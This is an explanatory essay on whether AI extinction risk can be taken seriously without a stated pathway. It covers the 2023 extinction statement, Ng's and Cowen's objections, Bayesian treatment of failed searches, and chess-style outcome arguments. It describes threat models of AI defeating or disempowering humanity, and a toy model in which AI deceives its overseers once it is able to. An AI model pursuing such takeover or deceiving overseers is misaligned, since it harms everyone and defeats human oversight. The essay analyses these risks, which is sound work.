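# "How could AI kill everyone?": whether a risk can be taken seriously when no one can say how it would happen

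## What the objection asks for

Some prominent researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think the technology could one day lead to human extinction. Many people who hear this ask for a pathway, meaning a sequence of causes that leads from an AI system's existence or use to a catastrophe. Some go further and object that nobody need take AI catastrophe seriously until someone states a concrete and plausible pathway. This objection became prominent in mid-2023, when several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that included no pathway.

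### The 2023 statement and the replies to it

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. The statement's signatories want the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) put their number at more than 350. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

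The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. He left out remedies for a similar reason, saying in remarks carried by TechYes that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message." People could therefore sign without endorsing a particular pathway or policy.

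Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, answered a week later in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of the company's newsletter, The Batch. He accepted that AI carries risks such as bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power, but wrote, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." Fears of extinction reminded him of earlier panics over new inventions, such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever. But he respected several of the signatories and promised to ask people who were worried.

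By October Ng had consulted people about how AI could kill everyone, and he reported their answers in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Some feared that a bad actor would use AI to make a bioweapon. Others feared that an AI system would wipe out humanity inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species without noticing. Ng found these answers "frustratingly vague and nonspecific." He thought they amounted to saying that it could happen, which he could not disprove, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth will never lead hostile aliens here.

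A professor of AI had made the same complaint in the week of the statement, in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. The professor knew many of the signatories and thought well of them, but could find "no tangible scenario" in anything they had published. The center's website listed eight categories of risk, among them weaponisation, manipulation of the news, oppressive regimes and a gradual loss of people's capacity to govern themselves. To the professor, only weaponisation looked capable of ending the species, and there the center seemed mainly worried about chemical weapons, which are already banned. Two weeks earlier, senators had twice asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for his worst case, and he spoke only of "significant harm to the world." The professor concluded that the burden of explaining how extinction would happen falls on those who assert the risk.

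The question came up again in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, a later, undated round-up from The Conversation. The editors cite Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades and remark that experts do not agree on whether or how it might happen. They asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no.

### Which catastrophe?

The question "How could AI kill everyone?" is about extinction, the hardest to reach of several possible outcomes. A plague that killed 99 percent of the world's eight billion people would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would leave 80 million survivors. An explanation of how extinction could happen must also cover how those people would die, including the ones on remote islands and in sealed bunkers.

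Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over its future, whether or not people survive. Existential catastrophe, the broadest of these terms, covers extinction, disempowerment and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its probability therefore can't be lower than that of extinction, and it can be higher because some existential catastrophes leave people alive. Someone could put extinction at 1 percent and existential catastrophe at 10 percent without contradiction.

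Writers who worry about AI often mean more than extinction. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* gives extinction as the paradigm case but also includes disempowerment, vast numbers of deaths and a dystopian world. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could "defeat" humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* treats extinction as only one possible form of takeover. Others focus on extinction. "P(doom)" is a common shorthand for the odds of existential catastrophe from AI, but the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), as quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please!, use it in *The Economics of p(doom)* for human extinction, which they regard as the main contributor to those odds.

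In the Freethink article, the professor doubts that a loss of self-government could lead to extinction. A defender of the center's list can agree and reply that a permanent loss of self-government is already an existential catastrophe. The professor can answer that the signatories chose the word "extinction" and that Freethink's readers are entitled to hold them to it. A pathway that satisfies one of them may therefore not satisfy the other.

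### Three versions of the objection

People who raise the objection draw different conclusions from the lack of a known pathway, and the Freethink article alone supports three.

On the evidential version, the lack of a stated pathway is a reason to think the catastrophe improbable. If clever and worried people have looked for a way it could happen and found nothing solid, there is probably no easy way. A related argument starts from the obstacles. An essay in Noema describes extinction by a rogue AI as "extremely unlikely," partly because a superintelligent system would first have to overcome many physical limits and constraints. On this argument, the fact that nobody can describe a way past those constraints suggests that they would stop such a system.

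The explanatory version is that a claim with no pathway attached is too vague for anyone to judge. Ng's comparison with the aliens is an example, since he was complaining that he had nothing he could check. The professor similarly wrote that extinction is a specific event which "calls for very specific explanations." Strictly taken, the explanatory version supports no probability, low or high. It therefore conflicts with the evidential version, since someone who finds a claim too vague to assess has no grounds for calling it improbable. Ng moves between the two versions when he says that he cannot evaluate the arguments but also calls the fears "overblown."

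The practical version of the objection is that without a pathway, nobody knows what to do. The professor lamented "a generic sense of alarm, without any possible actions we can take." A later letter of Ng's, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, shows how much a pathway can help. It considers one specific danger, a terrorist or a state using AI to build a bioweapon, and suggests remedies. Developers could keep classified or hard-to-get knowledge out of their training data, and companies that manufacture organisms could screen their customers more strictly. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, makes a broader form of the complaint. It recommends that people talk less about what to worry about and more about what to do, with room for extreme risks as long as they don't dominate the discussion.

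A person can accept the practical version of the objection and still think the danger is large. An astronomer who was sure that something would strike the Earth next year, but didn't know what or where, would have good reason to be alarmed but could recommend very little.

### "How could it?" and "Why would it?"

People who ask for a pathway are usually asking two questions. The first is about ability: whether an AI system, or a person with its help, could kill or overpower everyone. The second is about motive: why the system would act in a way that led to that result. The motive need not involve malice or even awareness. The people who told Ng that AI might destroy humanity as a side effect were describing a system that pursues something else and is unaware of the harm.

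Karnofsky treats the question of whether AI could defeat humanity separately from why it would try. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he asks readers to suppose that AI systems have, "for whatever reason," set out to defeat humanity, and he argues only that they could succeed. He leaves the reason to a companion essay on Cold Takes, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He thinks the ability alone should cause worry, because very few things could end civilization if they tried, and anyone who builds another should ask why it would be safe. A reader who accepts that AI could defeat humanity but denies that it would try will still find the argument incomplete.

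In a later letter, Ng in effect tests each question with the other held fixed. He gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a software function that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and said that humans are the biggest cause of them. In numerous attempts with different wordings, GPT-4 never called the function, and chose measures such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng had given the model the pretended ability to do harm, so the results are evidence about its motive. He concluded that the chance of an AI wiping out humanity by accident, in pursuit of an innocent but badly specified goal, is "vanishingly small." His test addressed the right question, but one model's behaviour in 2023 is weak evidence for a conclusion about all later systems.

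With bioweapons, Ng took the terrorist's motive as given and asked how much ability AI would add. An attack takes planning, experimentation, manufacturing and a launch. If AI speeds up a step that accounts for 10 percent of the work, at least 90 percent remains, however fast that step becomes. (Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.) Ng had seen no evidence that AI would greatly speed up the whole process.

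Neither result would establish the other. If GPT-4 had fired the imaginary missiles, Ng still would not have learned whether an AI system could get real ones. And proof that AI makes bioweapons easy to build would not show whether an AI system would ever try to build one.

### Tyler Cowen's demand for a model

Ng and the Freethink professor would have accepted a convincing scenario. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wanted much more. In his Marginal Revolution post *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he looked for the leading paper on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He wanted a peer-reviewed paper in a leading science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" that worked toward the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. A formal model sets out its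 assumptions explicitly, usually as equations, and derives the outcome from them. Calibrating a model means choosing its numbers to fit what people have observed.

Cowen asked GPT-4 the question. It named a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but acknowledged that the report had no calibrated model and that the book was not a refereed article. Cowen took this to mean "nothing, there is no such paper." He had also asked several people who ought to know, but one replied "zero" and none gave him a concrete answer.

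Cowen argued that a large risk should be easy to model. If the chance of catastrophe were 99 percent, or 80, or even 30, somebody should be able to show the basic mechanics and how the pieces fit together. He also thought that people who believe the whole future is at stake ought to be obsessed with producing such a paper, if only to persuade everyone else. Yet writers who worry about AGI, he said, cite heavily on almost any other subject. He asked young readers what they would infer about an unrelated field with so few published models. In an episode of the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he compared AI risk with COVID and climate change. Both have models, which people may like or dislike, and researchers test them against data.

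His demand is therefore an especially strict form of the evidential version, combined with much of the explanatory version. He wrote that the absence of a model does not mean the claims about extreme risk are wrong, and he suggested that readers treat the demand as a preliminary to the debate. His scepticism also rests on a separate argument, made in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of such a radical technology.

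Cowen's response to Hendrycks shows more clearly what he expected a model to do. Hendrycks had argued in a paper that natural selection would favour AI systems over humans, and he put the probability of doom above 80 percent. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen named two assumptions that any model of the process should include. The first is that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, so selection pushes toward systems that serve their users. The second comes from the economics of contracts. An employer who cannot watch an employee closely can still write a contract that rewards good work, and people might do the same with AI. If AI systems are indifferent to risk, such contracts might get the best possible work out of them. If they dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount, and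 if they shirk altogether, people might stop investing in them. Both assumptions concern motive, and Cowen could not find either properly worked out in Hendrycks's paper. He asked how well tested a model should be before its author announces a figure like 80 percent.

Cowen's readers sent him papers. *Where's the foom?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists three: *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The poster had been looking for a model independently, and thought Cowen was "perfectly justified" in asking why none existed after so many millions of words. One commenter replied that calculating a risk requires a science to base it on, which physicists had when they calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that no general science of intelligence exists yet.

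### What each version would need

Defenders of the evidential version have to show that a missing pathway would be surprising if the danger were real. For that, capable people must have searched for a pathway in a way that would probably have found one if it existed. Cowen argues from the lack of a refereed model, so his version also requires that the subject allows such a model and that the people able to build one had good reason to publish it in a journal.

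The explanatory version depends on the claim that nobody can judge how probable a catastrophe is without judging the steps that lead to it. Its defenders would have to explain why a beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves, but nobody can make a similar prediction about AI. They would also have to say how much detail is enough, because the people Ng spoke to did name a bioweapon and an inadvertent extinction, and he found both too vague.

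The practical version of the objection is compatible with any probability of catastrophe. Its defenders must show that useful precautions depend on knowing the pathway, so that a government or company that doesn't know one can only guess what to do. A measure that reduced the danger across many pathways would count against them, and so would research that made the pathways easier to find.

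## When the lack of a known pathway is evidence against a risk

The evidential version of the objection holds that a failed search for a pathway makes AI catastrophe less probable. How much less depends on how likely people were to have found a pathway by now if the danger is real. Seeing no elephant when you glance round a kitchen is enough to rule one out, but seeing no ants is only weak evidence that there are none, because a glance would probably miss them.

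### What a failed search shows

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before considering that evidence. Let R be the claim that the risk is real, in the sense that the catastrophe will happen unless somebody prevents it. Let N be the observation that an honest search finds no convincing pathway. P(N|R) is the probability that the search fails if the risk is real, and P(N|not R) is the probability that it fails if the risk isn't real. The probability of the risk after a failed search is then:

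P(R|N) = P(R) × P(N|R) / [P(R) × P(N|R) + P(not R) × P(N|not R)]

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, P(N|R) divided by P(N|not R), where N means that a search found no pathway and R means that the risk is real. If the ratio is 1, the search was equally likely to fail whether or not the risk is real, so its failure is no reason to change one's mind. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more a failed search counts against the risk.

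Here is an example with invented numbers. Imagine 1,000 suspected hazards, of which 100 are real, so the prior for each is 10 percent. Searchers look for a pathway to every one. Among the 900 that aren't real, the search fails 95 percent of the time, which makes 855 failures. (In the other 45 cases the searchers convince themselves of a pathway that wouldn't work.) The number of real hazards for which the search also fails depends on P(N\|R):

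| P(N\|R) | Likelihood ratio | Real hazards among the failed searches | Probability of the risk after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 of 860 | about 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 50 of 905 | about 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 90 of 945 | about 9.5% |

A P(N|R) of 0.05 suits a well-understood hazard. Engineers know how bridges collapse, so when a competent team inspects a bridge and can't find a way for it to fall, people can drive over it. When the searchers barely understand the hazard, 0.9 is a better figure, and their failure to find a pathway hardly changes the estimate of the risk.

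Much of the disagreement about AI is over which figure applies. A critic can point out that capable people have worried about AI for some 20 years and had strong incentives to find a pathway. A defender can answer that the systems don't exist yet, so people looking for a pathway have to guess what those systems could do, and expertise in a neighbouring subject may not help. In *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) recalls Admiral William Leahy telling President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy said he was speaking "as an expert in explosives," but the bomb worked by nuclear fission, and an expert on ordinary explosives would have doubted it whether or not it could work.

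N also depends on what counts as "convincing". A judge who rejects every pathway will observe N whether or not the risk is real, so observing N is not evidence against the risk. A very demanding standard can weaken the evidential version for the same reason. Cowen's standard, a refereed and calibrated model, may be so demanding that N was almost certain from the start.

People who worry about AI and say that the lack of a known pathway is almost no evidence against a risk should also be cautious about treating a vivid scenario as strong evidence for it. With P(N|R) at 0.9, finding a pathway would raise the probability only from 10 to about 18 percent, because the 45 mistaken pathways would outnumber the 10 correct ones. With P(N|R) at 0.05, finding one would raise the probability to about 68 percent.

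Critics can easily count the same evidence twice. If someone estimated the risk at 10 percent partly because nobody had found a pathway, the estimate already accounts for the failed search, so that search can't justify lowering it again.

### Named and unnamed pathways

The total risk is the risk from pathways that somebody has named plus the risk from pathways that nobody has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the total is 10 percent, with 6 points from named pathways and 4 from unnamed ones. A critic then shows that every named pathway is impossible. That removes 6 of the original 100 points, so the risk is now 4 out of 94, or about 4.3 percent. The same refutations would have left about 0.6 percent if named pathways had accounted for 9.5 of the 10 points, and about 9.1 percent if they had accounted for only 1.

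Refuting the named pathways often reveals something about the unnamed ones, though this calculation assumes it doesn't. If 20 proposed pathways all fail because an AI system could not get control of a factory, the same obstacle would probably block many that nobody has thought of. If they fail for 20 unrelated reasons, the next one may well succeed. Critics therefore make a stronger case by refuting a step that many pathways share than by refuting scenarios one at a time. The Noema essay's appeal to physical limits is an argument of this kind, and if it is sound, it reduces the risk from both named and unnamed pathways.

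Someone who worries about AI may also keep their estimate of the risk at 10 percent as one proposed pathway after another is refuted. That is consistent only if the refuted pathways contributed little to the estimate, or if the person has found a separate reason to think unnamed pathways are more probable. Otherwise the person is just moving probability from refuted pathways to ones nobody can examine.

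Nielsen seems to worry mostly about dangers no one has identified yet. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin," a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. He says nobody knows of one yet, and he offers his candidates as illustrations. He worries that such a recipe may exist, and that superintelligent AI could quickly uncover what would otherwise take centuries to find.

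One of his candidates, mirror bacteria, shows how a pathway can move from the unnamed part to the named. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists believe that immune defences would fail to recognise them, and that they could spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. Until recently, researchers were working on basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity. Then many of them published a warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. A list of biological dangers drawn up a few years earlier might well have left mirror bacteria out. The unnamed part is probably still large if searchers keep adding entirely new kinds of danger to such lists, and probably small if the lists have barely changed after years of serious effort.

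### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of what they would change. He called this radical uncertainty, and thought that people who reason their way into fearing extinction are under an illusion of predictability. He also suspected that such reasoning is biased toward pessimism, because destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a transformed society would hold together. People who reason from scratch, he thought, become gloomier the longer they go on. He accepted that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility," but thought the same of every other future anyone might imagine, and concluded that society should "take the plunge."

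The suspected bias would weaken the evidential version if it is real. If convincing stories of doom are easy to produce even when there is no danger, then P(N|not R) is well below the 0.95 in the example. If it were 0.5, and P(N|R) were also 0.5, a failed search would be no evidence at all. Cowen can avoid this problem because he complains of a missing model, which is much harder to produce than a story. Ng and the Freethink professor asked for a convincing scenario, so they could not avoid it as easily.

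The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine." Alexander couldn't tell how Cowen reached that conclusion, so he tried three ways of supplying the missing step.

The first relies on base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases. Things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so perhaps only a strong argument should move anyone away from a very low estimate. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The situation is extremely uncertain and has no base rate, yet nobody would conclude that the ship is harmless. With AI, he says, people can choose a base rate to suit their conclusion. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture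 has wiped out humanity, which gives a rate of about 0 percent. But he also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded its predecessor and wiped it out, which gives about 100 percent. The second count is loose, since a species that gradually evolves into its successor wasn't killed by it. Still, Cowen had given no argument for preferring the first rate.

Alexander's second attempt counts possibilities, which wrongly assumes that they are all equally specific and equally likely. If AI could turn out in 100 ways and extinction is one of them, this method puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent. The aliens, likewise, might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or might want only to buy uranium. Inventing another hundred harmless reasons for their visit would lower the estimated danger without making the Earth any safer.

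The third possibility is that Cowen gives no weight to a danger that nobody has proved. Alexander compares this with the early days of the coronavirus pandemic, when, as he tells it, doctors found that nobody had studied whether the virus spread between people and announced that there was "no evidence" that it did. Their literature search would have found nothing whether or not the virus spread, so in Bayesian terms the likelihood ratio was close to 1. But if there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, Alexander suspects that it doesn't, because most things don't, so his low estimate comes from the base rate.

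Alexander shows that uncertainty alone can't justify a low probability. Nor can it justify a high one, so someone who takes Cowen's uncertainty seriously should also distrust forecasts of near-certain doom.

The reply doesn't settle where the prior should come from, and the prior can matter more than the evidence. If two people agree that P(N|R) is 0.5 and P(N|not R) is 0.95, but one starts with a prior of 1 percent and the other with 50 percent, a failed search for a pathway lowers the first person's estimate to about 0.5 percent and the second's to about 34 percent. Almost all of their remaining disagreement comes from their priors.

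Alexander offers a rule for total uncertainty. If you have no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic," he says, you should assign a probability of 50 percent. But the rule gives contradictory answers when outcomes overlap or can be divided up in different ways. Someone with no idea how AI will turn out could give 50 percent to extinction, 50 percent to permanent disempowerment with survivors, and 50 percent to a happy future, although only one of the three can happen. So the rule needs a privileged way of dividing up the future, and Alexander had just faulted the list of 100 possibilities for assuming one. His own estimate of 33 percent comes from having thought about the question a lot, but the Astral Codex Ten essay doesn't show how he reached it, so Cowen could fairly ask him for the same kind of argument he demanded from Cowen.

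### Apes and ground sloths

Another reply to Cowen concerns P(N|R) directly. A commenter on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a 2023 discussion thread, asks readers to go back 10 million years. Suppose somebody claimed that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the existence of the descendants of ground sloths, and somebody else wanted a mathematical model to test against data. The commenter would "have no idea how to do that." The apes and the sloths lived on different continents, a ground sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no slowly rising number of sloths killed by apes to extrapolate from. Anyone worried about the sloths would have to tell speculative stories in which apes invent weapons, and Cowen would probably not accept those as a model.

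Humans did reach the Americas, and many scientists think their hunting helped wipe out the ground sloths. Cowen had remarked in Marginal Revolution that evolutionary biology is full of models and asked why nobody applied them to AI. The sloth example comes from evolutionary biology, and it suggests that even a biologist with those models would have failed to show how humans would endanger the sloths.

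The example makes a high P(N|R) plausible, but it can't show that the prior for AI should be high. The commenter picked the apes knowing that their descendants would threaten the sloths. Nearly all the other animals alive ten million years ago had descendants that never threatened sloths on another continent. An observer who warned about every one of those animals, apes included, would have raised thousands of false alarms and been right once. To use the example against the evidential version, a defender still needs an independent reason to think that AI resembles those apes, such as its growing intelligence.

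Other people in the thread thought that at least parts of the problem could be modelled. One offered $300 for a model of how an AI system's ability would grow as it used that ability to improve itself. The commenter noted that a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, can also technically improve itself but never becomes rapidly more capable, so the shape of the growth curve matters. The commenter also suggested checking whether the model implies that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982, since such a model would predict disaster whether or not the danger was real. Someone else built a simple model in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then rapidly become worse aligned once they can deceive their overseers. The builder sent it to Cowen and reported that he agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence."

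### Pathways that people keep to themselves

N means that a search has failed to find a pathway, but the public sees only that nobody has published one. Someone who discovers a cheap way to kill millions of people has a good reason not to publish it. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design so simple that he was unwilling to describe it. McPhee published the remarks in a book, and even without the design, they prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

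Secrecy matters most where searchers are most likely to succeed. If half of those who find a convincing pathway for the hazard with a P(N|R) of 0.05 keep it secret, the public would hear of no pathway in 52.5 percent of cases where the risk is real and 97.5 percent of cases where it is not. Hearing nothing would therefore lower a 10 percent prior only to about 5.6 percent, whereas knowing that a search had failed would lower it to about 0.6 percent.

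Anyone who has no pathway can claim to be keeping one secret. Secrecy is also a better excuse for some pathways than for others. The people who told Ng that a bad actor might build a bioweapon had reason to be vague whatever they knew, but an account of how people might gradually hand over control to AI systems would be of little use to someone who wanted to kill people. It is often possible to publish an outline without the instructions, as the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria did. Secrecy therefore explains a lack of instructions better than the lack of an outline, and many people who raise the objection would accept an outline.

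Someone can prove later that they knew a secret by posting a cryptographic hash of it now. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and the only practical way to recover the text from it is to guess. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, who knew of an unpublished paper by Anthropic, posted a hash of its title. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having AI models guess every plausible wording. A longer text would have been much harder to guess. But a hash can only show that someone had a certain text, so posting the hash of a secret pathway would not show that the pathway is correct.

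### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders had to judge the danger without seeing how it worked. The companies said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

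They had several reasons to believe in it. Two competitors reported the same kind of finding, and both were moving up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The competitors had also told the US government, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to hurry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then vouched for the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and "valid" but would not identify the algorithms.

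These grounds overlap somewhat. The British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say that his staff had reproduced it. The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and both companies benefit if people think their models are powerful. Moving to the new standards early costs money, but they would have had to move eventually. Even so, it is hard to see why intelligence agencies in two countries would endorse a finding that their own mathematicians could show to be false.

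Anthropic's record helped too, because its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two earlier attacks in July. One was on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A subtler attack that only speeds up a calculation, like the one on AES, is harder to verify. With a practical attack, a company could even prove its claim without revealing the method, by breaking a key that an outsider supplies.

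Other claims that week had much less support. On December 1 the computer scientist Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, condemned "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI companies cracking encryption. The NSA's warning came out the next day, but he was right about some of the rumours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of the early talk to a misreading of a blog post by Aaronson, who had only predicted that the companies were keeping such discoveries secret. On December 4 Martin Shkreli jokingly claimed that someone had proved a sweeping result about quantum computing, and an OpenAI executive had to deny it. Neither the joke nor the NSA's warning came with a public mechanism, but only the warning had the backing of people who had seen the evidence.

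Experts also tried to infer the mechanism from how the NSA had behaved. Its advisory told operators to look for several older kinds of encryption, including most elliptic curves, which many secure connections rely on. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The agency's earlier guidance had already favoured larger curves and long keys for RSA, an older method, so he would have expected those choices with or without a new attack. Advice that the agency would have given anyway has a likelihood ratio near one, so it is weak evidence of a new discovery. Valsorda had better evidence of urgency, which was that the agency now accepted a hybrid method it had previously advised against.

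In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steve Bellovin of Columbia University noted that the NSA still accepted RSA and suggested that AI had made no progress on factoring, the problem RSA's security probably rests on. Yet in a post quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had received a briefing, told people to assume that RSA was affected too. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite listed three possible explanations: a new attack on current encryption, a more efficient quantum attack, or better error correction for quantum computers. He saw no public information favouring any of them.

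Outsiders could thus be fairly confident that a weakness existed while knowing little about what it was or how serious. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge its severity because of mixed messages, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The British agency confirmed the discovery but kept its existing 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

A claim that AI could kill everyone has much less support of this kind. Like the cryptography warning, the 2023 statement on extinction had the endorsement of rival companies' leaders, but its signatories did not say that they were withholding a pathway, and no agency announced that it had examined one and found it valid. No one could demonstrate a way of killing everyone as harmlessly as a company can break a test key. But a government laboratory could privately check one step of a pathway, such as whether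 an AI system can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and publish its conclusion without the instructions.

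## Predicting an outcome without predicting how it comes about

Some arguments for AI catastrophe are outcome arguments, which predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it, so they contain no steps that a laboratory could check. The usual example is a beginner playing chess against a master. The beginner can be sure of losing without foreseeing any of the master's moves. Many people who worry about AI think humanity would be in the same position against a much more intelligent machine.

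### Kasparov and the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the reasoning in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagined Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he could only guess the best move he could find himself, and he would guess the same move for either player. By calling Kasparov the better player, he meant that he expected the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. This is a real prediction because Kasparov could lose.

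His other example is a drive to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't tell whether the friend at the wheel will turn left or right at the next junction, but knows the car will end up at the airport. Most predictions instead work forward from the present. Others use a formula, which can give the intermediate states as well as the final one. If a coin turns over once a minute, the formula that gives the face it will show after 100 minutes also gives the face after 37.

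The passenger does have to know that the friend driving wants to get them there in time, can plan a route, and knows the city. An argument that predicts only the outcome therefore needs evidence about aims and competence instead of evidence about steps.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, apply this reasoning to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare a superintelligent system to Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human with moves nobody can predict. They say it is an "easy call" that such a system would defeat humanity, but a "hard call" how it would do so.

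For this argument to end in extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares also need a claim about what the system would try to do. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. They accept that skill at steering doesn't determine the destination, just as two equally able generals can fight on opposite sides. A Lawfare review explains that they mean goals in the mundane sense that a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win, not desires in an emotional sense. But the programmers of the chess engine Stockfish chose its goal, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems strange goals that nobody chose. A system pursuing such a goal would take resources that people need, much as people clear the forests where orangutans live without wishing them any harm.

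### Chomp

In some games, mathematicians can prove which player can always win without knowing how. One is Chomp, which the mathematician David Gale introduced. Two players, Ann and Ben, share a rectangular chocolate bar with a poisoned square in the top-left corner. On each turn, a player picks a remaining square and eats it, along with any remaining squares in the rectangle between it and the bottom-right corner. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. Ann moves first, and she can always win on any bar with more than one square.

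Bodwin and Grossman (2019) set out the proof in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*. It needs one fact from game theory, that either Ann or Ben must have a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whatever the other does. *Hanf numbers for poset games* (2025) takes this from Zermelo's theorem, but for Chomp we can also show it directly. Every turn removes chocolate, so the game must end, and it can't end in a draw. A player who faces only the poisoned square has lost. Working backward from there, we can classify every other position, including the full bar, as winning if some move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and as losing otherwise.

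Now suppose Ben has the winning strategy. Ann opens by eating only the bottom-right square. Ben must have a winning reply, so he picks some square X and eats the block from X to the bottom-right corner. That block includes the square Ann ate, so the bar now looks as it would if Ann had opened at X, and it is a losing position for the player to move. Ann could therefore have opened at X and left Ben in that losing position. This contradicts the assumption that Ben wins whatever Ann does, so Ann must have the winning strategy.

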